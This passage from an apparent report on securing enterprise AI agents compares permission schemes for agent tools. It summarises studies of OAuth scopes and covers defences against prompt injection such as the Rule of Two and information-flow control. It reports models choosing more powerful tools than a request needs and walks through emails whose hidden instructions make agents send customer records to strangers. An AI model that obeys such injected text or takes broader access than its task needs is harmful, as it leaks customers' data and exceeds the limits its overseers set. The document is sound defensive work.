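Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% of the tools they should have let through. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary stops to 7%. At the 14% rate, a rule that blocks the company's 12 delete or administer tools would miss one or two of them. Ordinary tools are probably easier to label than Yan's deliberately hard selection. But neither the model nor the people had access to the tools' code, so a description that omits a deletion could lead both to the wrong label. Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to be a security boundary by themselves. They could still save an administrator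 time as a first draft, especially if a person checks every tool that the model labels harmless.

OAuth-style scopes are a poor substitute for labeling tools directly. When Yan derived labels by first assigning each tool to a broad read, write or admin scope, the complete set of labels matched the human labels for 16.7% of the 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model. Part of this gap is due to the scoring, because a broad scope expands into several labels and seldom matches a tool that has only one. When only the main labels were compared, the scopes matched for 75.8% of tools and the model for 90%.

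Vendors can also make it harder to set separate permissions for different actions by merging tools. In October 2025, GitHub combined four tools for reviewing proposed code changes into one, `pull_request_review_write` (GitHub, 2025). An argument called `method` now determines whether a call creates, submits or deletes a pending review. In January 2026, GitHub reduced its project-management tools to `projects_list`, `projects_get` and `projects_write` (GitHub, 2026). GitHub merges tools because their definitions take up space in the model's context, and the January change saved about 23,000 tokens.

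The merged tools keep reading separate from writing, so a read-only rule still works. A rule that allows editing but blocks deletion works only if the host or a gateway inspects the `method` argument. If the administrator labels the review tool by the most destructive call it accepts, blocking deletion also stops the agent from creating reviews. A company that depends on such connectors may be able to enforce only two of its four function classes on them.

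An administrator can sometimes limit an agent by function without labelling tools. Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* explains how to restrict a credential by type of web request in Claude Tag, a beta product in which Claude works inside the chat service Slack. An administrator can permit GET requests, which normally fetch data, and refuse DELETE requests. This works only for services that follow these conventions for request types, and some use POST requests for everything, including deletion.

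### What belongs to the service

The case for grouping by connector is that many of the facts behind a permission are facts about a service.

Grouping by function does not capture data sensitivity, since payroll data is sensitive whether an agent reads, edits or exports it. OpenAI advises administrators to consider whether the source system holds sensitive information before they enable an app. Limits on content also differ by service. In ChatGPT, an administrator can block whole shared drives in Google Drive, site collections in SharePoint, or Outlook messages that carry certain sensitivity labels. These limits apply to different kinds of objects, so they cannot share one row in a table of functions.

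Grouping by connector also makes it easier to decide who should approve access, because services have owners. The head of finance, for example, can decide whether agents may change payroll records, and will have to explain any mistake. Few companies have anyone who could take responsibility for write access across 12 unrelated systems. Anthropic's training course for administrators suggests that whoever owns the data risk should approve write access to a connector.

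Employees also usually give consent one service at a time. By default, each employee signs in to each connected service separately, and the resulting token works only for that service. Each service also processes data on its own infrastructure and under its own terms, as Anthropic's connector guide notes, so a legal review of one vendor doesn't cover another.

Access is easiest to revoke when the company can remove one service at a time. For Claude Tag, Anthropic recommends a dedicated account for the agent in each service. The service's logs then show the agent's activity separately, and an administrator can cut off the agent without affecting any employee's access. Anthropic also suggests read access for documents, data warehouses, monitoring and sales systems, but read and write access for code and issue tracking.

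### Where each structure fails

Grouping by function fails when a class contains tools of very different sensitivity. The company's 150 read tools might include one that searches a public wiki and one that opens payslips. If "read" is set to allow, every agent can open any payslip that its user's account can reach. If it is set to ask, people have to approve each wiki search. Yan's labels keep data sensitivity separate from the type of action because just reading a bank record exposes financial data.

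Cloud providers have run into this problem. Google's cloud platform has three basic roles, Owner, Editor and Viewer, which in effect group permissions by function across the whole platform. Google Cloud warns that these roles include thousands of permissions across all its services and should not be granted in production unless there is no alternative. Google Cloud's *Find the right predefined roles* recommends separate roles for storage and databases for a person who has to view stored files and administer databases, because a single role covering both might include many unrelated permissions. Oracle's verbs have similar exceptions. "Inspect" is supposed to leave out confidential content, but for access policies it returns the full text.

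The company could split "read" into ordinary and sensitive reading, which would make five classes and 25 settings, still a short list. However, every read tool would need a second label, and some tools would fit both classes, such as a file search that can return the lunch menu or a spreadsheet of salaries. As with the general SQL tool, the remedy is to limit what the connected account can access. Anthropic gives the same advice for Claude Tag, whose connectors have no setting for which pages or folders an agent can reach.

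Grouping by connector fails when one service has both harmless and harmful tools, as most useful services do. Blocking the mail connector prevents agents from searching mail, and allowing it lets them send mail. Setting it to "ask" produces a prompt for every search.

Splitting each connector by function solves this, but the administrator then has to enter the same decision up to 60 times to block deletion for all five staff groups. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 60 are right is about 55%. Grouping by function requires five entries, and the chance that all five are right is about 95%. Copying settings from one connector to another reduces the typing, but it can also copy a mistake.

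What a connector covers can also change. ChatGPT once had separate apps for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, but OpenAI has since moved their actions into the Google Drive app. The combined actions are on by default in Business workspaces, but Enterprise administrators have to enable them. An administrator who approved the Google Drive app for storing files may find that it now includes spreadsheet editing.

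### Comparing the two

For the illustrative company, the main differences are these:

| | By function | By connector |
|---|---|---|
| Review effort | 20 settings, plus 240 labels to keep accurate | 60 settings, plus labels for any connector that gets split |
| Precision | Separates reading from deleting, but not the wiki from payroll | Separates the wiki from payroll, but not reading from deleting |
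| Reach of one wrong setting | A whole class in every service: 150 tools for read, 12 for delete or administer | One service: 20 tools on average |
| Shutting off one service | No single setting does it | One setting per staff group |

The number of tools affected is only a rough measure of harm. Wrongly allowing the delete class exposes 12 tools, fewer than the average connector has, but those 12 could destroy data in several services. A wrong setting is also easier to spot in a list of 20 than in a list of 60. A wrong label affects only one tool, but it affects that tool for all five staff groups, and the settings screen doesn't show the error.

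Grouping by function works worst when an administrator needs to shut off a compromised service. If the ticket system's vendor reports a break-in, an administrator with only function settings would have to block reading, writing, sending and deletion everywhere, which would stop work in the other 11 services. Every policy therefore needs a way to turn off a single connector, even if function classes govern everything else.

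The switch may not be enough on its own. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* notes that changing an app's permission neither disconnects the app nor revokes access that the service already granted, so the administrator also has to disconnect the accounts or revoke the tokens at the service. The change may also be delayed. Atlassian's permission changes take effect immediately, but Anthropic warns that role changes can take up to 15 minutes.

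Other emergencies involve many services at once. Suppose emails with hidden instructions are reaching many employees and causing their agents to forward customer data. If tools are grouped by function, the administrator can block all 18 tools that send data outside the company by changing five settings. If they are grouped by connector, the administrator first has to find out, during the attack, which connectors have such tools. A company is better prepared if it can block tools both by function and by connector.

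### When each one suits

Grouping by connector suits a company with a few services, especially if they have different owners and hold data of different sensitivity. It also suits a company that has no reliable labels, since allowing or blocking a whole service doesn't require any. Its weakness is less serious if the connected accounts have narrow rights, for example if a database account can only read data.

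Grouping by function works well when one owner has many services of similar sensitivity, there are several staff groups, and someone has checked the labels. Atlassian's server comes close to this case. One company makes the apps, writes the tools and assigns the tools to the three rows, and the apps often hold related information about the same projects.

Most companies with a dozen varied services will do better with a function default and exceptions for particular connectors. Suppose the illustrative company's staff groups are support, engineering, sales, marketing and finance, and that only finance works with payroll. Its whole policy might be:

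| Where it applies | Rule | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| All services, all five groups | Allow read; ask for write and send outside; block delete or administer | 20 |
| Payroll, for the four other groups | Block the whole connector | 4 |
| Payroll, for finance | Ask for read; block write and send outside | 3 |
| Ticket system, for support and engineering | Allow write | 2 |

This takes 29 settings, compared with 240 in the full grid. A reviewer can read the default in a minute and then concentrate on the nine exceptions. The question about deletion is still quick to answer, because none of the exceptions loosens that class. But the policy needs a clear rule for which setting applies when a default and an exception conflict, and products differ on this.

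Several vendors already support or recommend something similar. ChatGPT's workspace default, with different settings for individual apps, works this way, as does Atlassian's table with its "Edit details" screen. In Anthropic's training course, a fictional company called Pluto gives every group read-only access to its file drive and wiki. It lets engineering write to the ticket tracker, because engineers file tickets all day, while a payments engineering group stays read-only. Anthropic recommends adding write access only after a group's work has shown the need. Narrowing access later breaks workflows that people have built, while widening it does not, so there is good reason to start with a strict default and loosen it one connector at a time.

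A default made up entirely of "ask" settles very little in advance, though it is short and looks cautious. In a second part of Yan's study, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions. One group approved or denied every action, a second reviewed only the actions that an automated review had not already allowed, and a third wrote one standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

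Participants who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than those who decided on every action themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that came up. Yan did not test rules grouped by connector, so the result doesn't favour either structure. The participants were ordinary users in a simulation with nothing of their own at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than the rest. An administrator can still infer that a function default should settle the clear cases with "allow" or "block" and keep "ask" for calls where a person is likely to notice something wrong.

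Each exception should have an owner and a reason, particularly if it loosens the default, because otherwise nobody will know later whether it is safe to remove. Some connectors will need different treatment for nearly every class and staff group. It is simpler to take these connectors out of the default and give each its own full set of 20 settings, as long as the list of exceptions states that the default no longer applies to them.

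## Checking whether one privilege scale fits every service

The illustrative company's default policy allows reading, asks before writing and blocks deletion in all 12 services. It ranks reading below writing everywhere. Within one service this is usually right, since an agent that can only read tickets can do less than one that can also edit them. The ranking is less obviously right across services, because one token might let an agent read every file the company stores while another lets it edit a single calendar.

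Many administrative tools also rank permissions on one scale. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, an organisation can class permissions as low, medium or high based on its own view of the risk. A Microsoft screen for reviewing connected apps gives each app one of these levels. Microsoft's security guidance recommends granting the permissions that give the least access a task requires, which assumes that somebody can identify them.

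Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested whether one privilege scale fits every service, using Microsoft's and Google's published tables of which OAuth scopes authorise which operations.

### Comparing two grants

Xu's method assigns no levels. For a scope *s*, let *M*(*s*) be the set of operations that the vendor lists for it. One scope is below another if its operations are a subset of the other's:

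*s* ≤ *t* if and only if *M*(*s*) ⊆ *M*(*t*)

A grant is a set of scopes that a connector holds at the same time. Its footprint is every operation that at least one of those scopes authorises, and grants compare by footprint in the same way. A grant is sufficient for a task if its footprint includes every operation the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a strictly smaller footprint.

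Two grants are incomparable if each authorises something the other does not. A set of grants in which every pair is incomparable is an antichain. A made-up ticket service with three scopes shows how one can arise:

| Scope | View tickets | Edit tickets | Delete tickets | View customers | View invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tickets.edit` | Yes | Yes | | | |
| `tickets.admin` | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
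| `all.read` | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the task is to view a ticket. All three scopes are sufficient. `tickets.admin` is not minimal, because `tickets.edit` is also sufficient and allows only some of the operations that `tickets.admin` does. But `tickets.edit` and `all.read` are both minimal, and neither contains the other, so the task has no single smallest grant. The vendor could fix this by adding a `tickets.read` scope that only allows viewing tickets, which both of those scopes would contain.

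Function classes would label `all.read` as read and `tickets.edit` as write, making `all.read` the preferred choice. That is reasonable if the main worry is a damaged ticket, but `tickets.edit` is the better choice if the invoices are confidential.

### How often there is no smallest grant

The Microsoft table covers Graph, the web interface through which apps reach mail, files and the staff directory in Microsoft 365. It links 919 permissions (Microsoft's word for scopes) to endpoints, the addresses at which an app performs operations. Xu counted 22,305 of these links across three modes: delegated access for work accounts, delegated access for personal accounts, and application access. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains that delegated permissions let an app act for a signed-in user, while application permissions give it direct access across the organisation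 with no user signed in.

The Google tables cover 23,852 methods in 517 APIs. Of the methods that need a scope, 46.0% accept any one of several scopes, and one method accepts any of 73.

Xu generated the tasks from the tables. Each Google task consisted of all the methods for one kind of resource, and each Graph task was a group of endpoints whose addresses begin the same way. A program then listed every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

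| Tasks | Number of tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, by resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The figure for personal accounts comes from only 24 tasks. Google's rate is much lower, probably because its scopes divide each service more finely. The grouping of Google's methods made little difference to its rate. Random groups of two, three or five methods from the same interface gave rates of 3.4% to 4.0%.

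These rates describe the published tables, and nobody has measured how often working agents encounter the problem. An agent that manages user accounts might encounter it daily, and one that mostly searches mail might never do so. The 147 work-account tasks with no single answer came from 51 distinct antichains, so an administrator who settles one antichain may settle several tasks at once.

The Graph rates also depend on Xu's assumption that each permission is enough by itself. Xu's reason is that the file records no case where one permission requires another. But *Weekly Permissions sync 2026-06-04* (marabooy, 2026), a proposed automated update to the file, contains an `AlsoRequires` entry for a security policy endpoint. The draft *Specification for Graph Permissions Model* defines such an entry as further permissions that an app must present alongside the first. If the file has many of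 these entries, some grants that the study counted as sufficient would fail, and the true rates could be higher or lower.

Asking for access in stages does not seem to add to the problem on Google, which lies mostly in the individual choices of scope. The Model Context Protocol recommends that agents start with few scopes and request more as they need them. Xu simulated this on 23,448 workflows of two to eight methods. A program that took the narrowest option at each step ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

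### How much a single level can distinguish

Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a `privilegeLevel` from 1 to 4. The draft specification describes this field as a hint about the risk of consenting to the permission, so Microsoft may not have meant it to rank every pair of grants. For a grant with several permissions, Xu used the highest level among them.

Google publishes no such level, so Xu adapted one from a benchmark that Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, built to test whether models choose more powerful skills and tools than a request needs. (A skill here is a reusable module that describes how to do one kind of task.) The FORTIS ladder has five levels:

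| Level | Role | Typical scope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observe | Metadata, such as unread counts |
| 1 | Read | The content of identified items |
| 2 | Modify | Local changes that a user can reverse |
| 3 | Execute | One action that a user cannot reverse |
| 4 | Bulk or administer | Many resources at once |

This ladder ranks tools by both the kind of action they take and how far it reaches. For example, Li and colleagues put a tool that searches mail without naming a folder or account at level 4, even though searching changes nothing. They also designed each request to have one lowest-privilege answer. When two of the researchers checked 200 requests, they disagreed on seven, mostly about whether one broad tool or several narrow ones granted less privilege.

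Xu rebuilt the privilege scale in several versions. The simplest assigns a level from the type of web request alone, such as GET for fetching data or DELETE for removing it, so it works the same way on both vendors' tables. Xu then counted how often each version gave two grants the same level. For comparison, Xu also used pairs from the same tasks in which one grant's footprint strictly contained the other's, so these pairs had a correct ranking.

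| Tables and scale | Incomparable pairs rated equal | Comparable pairs rated equal |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, work accounts, Microsoft's level | 67.4% | 61.0% |
| Graph, application, Microsoft's level | 74.4% | 61.1% |
| Graph, work accounts, request-type ladder | 92.0% | 66.0% |
| Graph, application, request-type ladder | 89.0% | 69.4% |
| Google, request-type ladder | 92.0% | 85.9% |

Microsoft's level gives the same rating to about six in ten comparable pairs, even though one grant in each pair is larger, so most of its ties come from having only four levels. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, the gap between incomparable and comparable pairs nearly disappeared for Microsoft's level, at −0.6 points for work accounts and +3.2 for application permissions. For the request-type ladder on Graph, the gaps were still 25.6 and 12.1 points, respectively.

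The ladder works more like function classes than Microsoft's level does, so its results better show what a four-class policy would miss. Giving two incomparable grants the same level isn't strictly an error, since no ranking of them is correct. But a reviewer who sees the same level on both has no reason to check how they differ.

Xu also sorted the incomparable pairs by cause. In 12.7% of the pairs on Google and 5% to 6% in the two main Graph modes, one grant reached more operations while the other changed more, which is the conflict that most directly contradicts "read is less than write". In the other pairs, the grants reached different sets of services, or one was a coarse permission over a small area and the other a fine permission over a large one. Function classes therefore seldom rank two grants in the wrong order. More often, they err by giving the same label to grants that differ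 greatly in how much they reach.

### A narrow writer and a broad reader

One Google task is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two grants are minimal for it:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods authorised | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods counted as changing something | 144 | 61 |

The first grant is about half the size of the second, but it lets an agent alter and delete data. The second, Google's read-only credential, lets an agent that needs one service read from 27. An administrator should choose the second if the main worry is damaged tables, or the first if it is leaked data. Under a rule that allows reading everywhere, the agent would get the second grant without anyone considering the other 26 services.

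It seems odd that the read-only grant includes 61 methods that "change something." Xu classified methods by request type and then removed those that looked like reads, so some of the 61 may be reads that that step missed.

Permission names can be misleading on Graph too. The permissions file that marabooy's update would change puts `Policy.Read.ApplicationConfiguration` at level 4 and lists DELETE and PATCH among the requests the permission authorises, although an administrator who classed it by name would put it under read.

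### Two grants at the same level

Two application permissions in Graph are each minimal for listing and creating the records of what apps may do on behalf of users. `Directory.ReadWrite.All` reaches 355 endpoints across the organisation's directory and beyond, while `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4, and the company's inventory would put both under delete or administer.

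The shared level may be fair as a warning, because an app that can create permission grants can extend access to others, so even the smaller permission needs careful control. But the level doesn't help in choosing between the two permissions, even though their reach differs more than thirtyfold. Endpoint counts are also only a rough guide to power. Robbins (2024) found in *Directory.ReadWrite.All Is Not As Powerful As You Might Think* that this permission allowed less than Microsoft's documentation stated.

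Most gaps are smaller than this, but gaps this large do occur in ordinary services. An app can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with a minimal grant that reaches 6 operations or with one that reaches 265. In the typical antichain, the widest grant reached 2.0 times as many operations as the narrowest for Google and 3.6 times for Graph work accounts. The ratio exceeded ten in 16.7% of the Google antichains and 27.5% of the Graph ones.

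### Which measure of reach to use

Xu compared the grants on four measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether the grant includes any administrative operation. For 28.7% of incomparable Google pairs, two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders, as they do for BigQuery. The share was 23.4% for Graph work accounts and 15.7% for application permissions.

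The remaining pairs matter more to an administrator. Nearly every pair differed on at least one measure, so when no two measures conflict, one grant is almost always smaller on at least one of the four measures and no larger on the others. This is true of about 71% of the Google pairs and 77% to 84% of the pairs in the two main Graph modes. A reviewer who has the four figures can usually pick the smaller grant without deciding which risk matters most, unless the data it reaches is unusually sensitive. For the other pairs, whoever owns the data has to make that judgement.

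None of the four measures accounts for whose data a grant reaches. The draft specification's author explains in a comment that `Read` covers a user's own resources while `Read.All` covers everyone's, and that the model cannot represent this difference. The same endpoint for reading mail may therefore give access to one mailbox or all of them.

### How models choose among grants

An agent may choose which scopes to request or which tool to call, so it matters whether models detect differences in reach. Xu gave a task and a list of grants to six leading models, each from a different vendor, and asked each model to pick one grant.

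In the first test, every grant on the list was minimal. When the models saw only the permission names, they picked the narrowest grant, meaning the one with the fewest operations, 54.6% of the time and the broadest 20.6% of the time. When the list also gave the number of operations in each grant, they picked the narrowest 79.9% of the time. Three of the models then did so at least 95.9% of the time, while the other three ranged from 53.1% to 76.5%. Adding the number also reduced plainly poor choices, those that another option matched or beat on all four measures, from 32.3% of picks to 12.9%.

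In the second test, the models chose from a mix of minimal and larger grants and were told to take the one that gave the least additional authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the narrowest in only 74.1%. In 18.1% of the decisions, the chosen grant gave access to at least twice as many operations as the narrowest. These models would score near 100% on a benchmark that checks only for minimality.

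The 99.0% result is little reassurance about agents in ordinary use. Li and colleagues gave ten models a list of skills without telling them to prefer the weaker ones. For 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, the models picked a skill with more privilege than the minimum or gave no usable answer. The missing instruction probably explains part of the difference, although the models and tasks also differed. Xu's models also chose from a complete list of grants that would work. A working agent has to write its own request, and it can ask for too much, too little or a scope that does not exist.

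Labels on tools may help in the same way as the operation counts. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added labels to tool descriptions from ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of choices between weaker and stronger tools. They measured how often a model used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones. In a trial of 100 scenarios, labelling tools as read, write or administer reduced this rate from 53% to 40% for one small model but left a larger one at about 55%. Labelling them as low, medium or high cost reduced the rate to 37% for the small model and 32% for the larger one.

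This is modest support for adding a graded label to the function class, since the margins were about nine points and there were only two models. It doesn't show which measure to grade, because the cost combined authority, scope, sensitivity and other factors into one number. A choice like the BigQuery one could be hidden in that number. The classes were also hard to assign consistently. An independent rater disagreed with Parkinson and colleagues on 27 of 150 tools, and 20 of those disagreements were about whether a tool belonged in write or administer.

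### Pairing each class with a measure of reach

The company can keep its four function classes, because they usually separate harmless calls from harmful ones within a service. It also needs to record what each connector's token allows. The inventory should list the services the token can access, the number of operations it authorises, how many of them change something, whether any are administrative, and whether the token covers one person's data or everyone's. Most of this is the same for all the tools that share a token, so the company needs about a dozen entries, one per connector, rather than 240, one per tool.

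The company can then tighten the default based on a token's reach. For example, it might allow reading automatically only when the token opens a single service and that service holds no data the owner has marked as sensitive. A read-only token for 27 services would fail that test, and someone would have to review it before an agent could use it. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, and none of these studies suggests a number.

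A reviewer deciding whether to approve a connector should see every minimal grant that would work, with the figures for each. MiniScope, a research system that computes a minimal set of permissions for an agent, already asks the user to approve the result, and Xu proposes showing the alternatives at that point. The approval should record which risk decided the choice, such as "narrower reach, because the other services hold customer data". If the vendor has already fixed a connector's scopes, the reviewer can at least ask whether a narrower set would work.

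These decisions should be dated because vendors add scopes. AdminDroid reports that Microsoft is adding Graph permissions for specific operations, so an app that only creates users no longer needs broader rights to manage them. A new permission like this can give a task a single smallest grant when it previously had none. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) suggests several ways to find new permissions, including a script that lists the current ones. An administrator could run such a script before each review.

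Sometimes every available grant is too broad, and offering the agent fewer tools does not limit what its token can access. In the BigQuery case, someone who stole the first token could change data in up to ten services, while someone who stole the second could read data from 27. Limiting the token's account to a single project, where the service allows it, reduces both risks.

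## Preventing harmful combinations of permitted tools

Narrower tokens limit what each connector can reach, but not what an agent can do by combining connectors. Suppose the company's support team answers hundreds of emails a day and wants its agent to send routine replies without approval. The agent needs separate connectors to read incoming messages, open customer records in the file store, and send mail. The mail administrator approves reading and sending, because support staff do both all day. The file administrator approves read-only access to the records.

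Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they let a stranger email the company a prompt injection that makes the agent open other customers' records and send them out. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents in shared data systems, quotes an incident report's conclusion that agents combine weaknesses and permissions into attack paths that separate reviews may miss. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker can trigger anything the agent could do for its user.

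### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known description of this pattern comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The trifecta consists of three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker controls and that could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data to an attacker

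The outward channel can be an email, a web request, an image that a tool loads, or a link that the user clicks. According to Willison, vendors fixed most of the reported cases in their own products by closing this channel, but they cannot do that when customers combine tools themselves. Since nobody has a fully reliable way to stop models from following injected instructions, Willison advises those customers to avoid the combination entirely.

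Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three without starting a new session with a fresh context window should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

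| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Theft of private data | Theft, unwanted actions and disruption |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Send data out | Send data out or change anything |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Supervise the agent |

The trifecta and Meta's three properties give different results for an agent that can read outside mail and can open and delete private files, but cannot send data out. Without an outward channel, the agent lacks one part of the trifecta, so an attacker cannot use it to steal the files. It still has all three of Meta's properties because it can delete files, which means an attacker could use it to destroy them.

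Meta's rule also misses some harmful combinations. In *New prompt injection papers*, from November 2025, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". That combination can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits the company's help pages could publish false refund terms. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that satisfies the rule should therefore still follow the company's function defaults, including the block on deletion.

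### Why labels and connector settings miss the problem

A setting on one connector doesn't account for what the agent can do with its other connectors. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a tool such as `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. The company's four function classes have a similar weakness because, although "send outside" identifies the tools that can send information out, "read" covers both tools that open private files and tools that bring in text from strangers.

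The inventory can fix this with three marks for each tool: P if it opens private data, U if it brings in untrusted content, and E if it can carry data outside the company. If *m*(*t*) is the set of marks on tool *t*, a group of tools completes the trifecta when

*m*(*t*₁) ∪ *m*(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ *m*(*t*ₙ) = {P, U, E}

The company's 240 tools form more than two million possible groups of three. People can't review them all, but once they have marked each tool, a program can test any group. Some tools need more than one mark. A tool that searches a whole mailbox gets both P and U, because the mailbox holds confidential messages and mail from strangers. A single connector can have all three marks, as Willison found with GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and publish proposed changes.

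The company has to supply the marks itself. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol has no field for a server to declare how sensitive the data it handles may be. Proposals for better annotations are still open.

Static separation applies the test to every tool an agent could call, while session tracking applies it to the tools the agent has already called and the one it is about to call.

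### Keeping connectors apart

Microsoft's Power Platform, a family of products for building apps, workflows and agents with little code, offers static separation through data groups. An administrator puts each connector in the Business, Non-Business or Blocked group. According to Microsoft's *Connector classification*, connectors in different groups cannot share data, so nobody can build an app or workflow that combines them. In an example from Microsoft's *Manage data policies*, the file service SharePoint and the sales system Salesforce are both in Business, so they can work together but not with Outlook.com, which is in Non-Business.

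Microsoft explains that the same policies apply to agents built in Copilot Studio, where a violation prevents the maker from publishing the agent. They also apply while an agent runs. A policy change usually takes full effect within an hour, but Microsoft's *Data policies* warns that it can take 24 hours in extreme cases.

This remedy doesn't require anyone to track what the model has read. It also works for some connectors that can't be blocked. Microsoft doesn't let administrators put Teams, SharePoint or Microsoft 365 Outlook in the Blocked group, but they can put one in Business and another in Non-Business.

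However, Microsoft designed the groups to separate business data from personal data, which is a different problem. An administrator would naturally put the company's mail and file store in Business, which could give an agent the whole trifecta within one group. To prevent that, the administrator has to assign connectors to groups by their P, U and E marks. Even then, a mail connector that can search old messages and send new ones has all three marks by itself.

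Static separation also forbids combinations that would be harmless in a particular task. According to Collab365's *Hidden DLP policies block Power Apps connector combinations*, people usually choose connectors to suit the work, so they may discover late in a build that policy forbids their design. Collab365 advises them to list every connector and data source for the administrator before adding another.

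Microsoft's newer advanced connector policies let administrators allow or block individual actions, so a company could permit reading mail but block sending it. However, they replace the Business and Non-Business groups with a single list of what is allowed, which cannot prevent two permitted connectors from being used together. Microsoft announced the policies' general availability in June 2026, but according to a later update in itelio's repost of the notice, it has disabled the feature and will announce a new date. Administrators who rely on the groups should keep the older policies running until something else enforces the separation.

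Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a version that sets permissions for each task. A classifier predicts which permissions the task needs, and fixed rules then remove dangerous combinations. For example, if the predicted permissions include both reading a database and sending external mail, the system removes the mail permission. Noyan has not yet tested how well this stops attacks, and acknowledges that companies often combine database reads with web requests to their own internal systems. A rule that cannot distinguish internal addresses from public ones would block that work too.

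### Tightening permissions during a session

Session tracking gives the agent all its connectors at the start, then restricts later calls according to what the agent has read. Meta describes a simple form in which an agent first browses the web, then makes a one-way switch to internal systems and loses its ability to communicate externally.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a more precise approach. Its system, FIDES, labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and how confidential it is, for instance by listing who may read it. Text that the model derives from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, if support staff and the customer may read a refund record, and support staff and lawyers may read a contract, only support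 staff may read a message based on both.

The host compares these labels with a policy before each call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most situations:

- **Trusted action:** the call may run if the agent decided to make it before untrusted data entered its context.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data may run if every recipient may already read that data.

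An agent can use a tool that sends data if it has read no untrusted content in the session or if the recipients are entitled to the data. It can therefore email anyone before it reads a stranger's message, but afterwards it can send information only to people entitled to have it.

Reading one outside email could restrict what the agent can do for the rest of a long session. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted results in variables hidden from the planning model. The agent can copy such a variable into a ticket without reading it. If it needs the content, it can query a separate model that has no tools, or open the variable and work under the stricter label.

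Microsoft announced FIDES as part of its Agent Framework in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026), but labels the feature experimental in its documentation. An administrator who buys a finished agent product cannot assume that its host tracks sessions.

Tracking can also miss some of the ways untrusted content influences an agent. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that this content can still have an effect after the model has reworded it, by affecting a decision, or through memory that carries over into later sessions. Starting a new session therefore removes the influence only if the agent keeps no memory of the old one. Cai and Wen's tool found more of these flows than FIDES did in a benchmark of 400 scenarios. Because it works offline, it can help with an audit but cannot stop a call in progress.

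### One session under both remedies

Suppose a support worker asks the agent to send a customer a notice the worker has typed, then to answer another customer's complaint about a late refund. The complaint contains hidden instructions to send other customers' records to a stranger. For simplicity, the inbox connector returns only the message the worker has open.

For static separation, the company puts the file store in one group and the inbox and outgoing mail in the other. The support agent uses the mail group. For session tracking, the agent has all three connectors, and the host follows these rules:

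- Before the agent reads outside text, it may send mail freely.
- After that, the host asks before each message.
- Once the agent has also opened private records, the host asks before a reply to the customer concerned and blocks mail to any other outside address.

| Step | Static separation | Session tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Send the typed notice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the complaint | Allowed | Allowed; the session becomes untrusted |
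| Open the customer's refund record | Blocked | Allowed; the session now holds private data |
| Reply with the refund date | Lost; only a general reply is possible | Ask; the worker sees the recipient and text |
| Send other customers' records to a stranger | Impossible without the file store | Blocked |
| Send the refund record to the company's outside accountant | Lost | Blocked; the worker needs a new session |

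Static separation prevents the theft, but it also prevents the agent from doing the task the support team most wanted to automate. The agent can still send a general reply without asking, even after reading the hidden instructions, so it could tell the customer something false. Willison's objection to the Rule of Two concerns this kind of harm.

Session tracking still allows the refund reply and blocks only the message to the accountant. But the worker who approves the reply would still have to notice errors, such as somebody else's account details in a reply addressed to the right customer.

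### When the work needs all three capabilities

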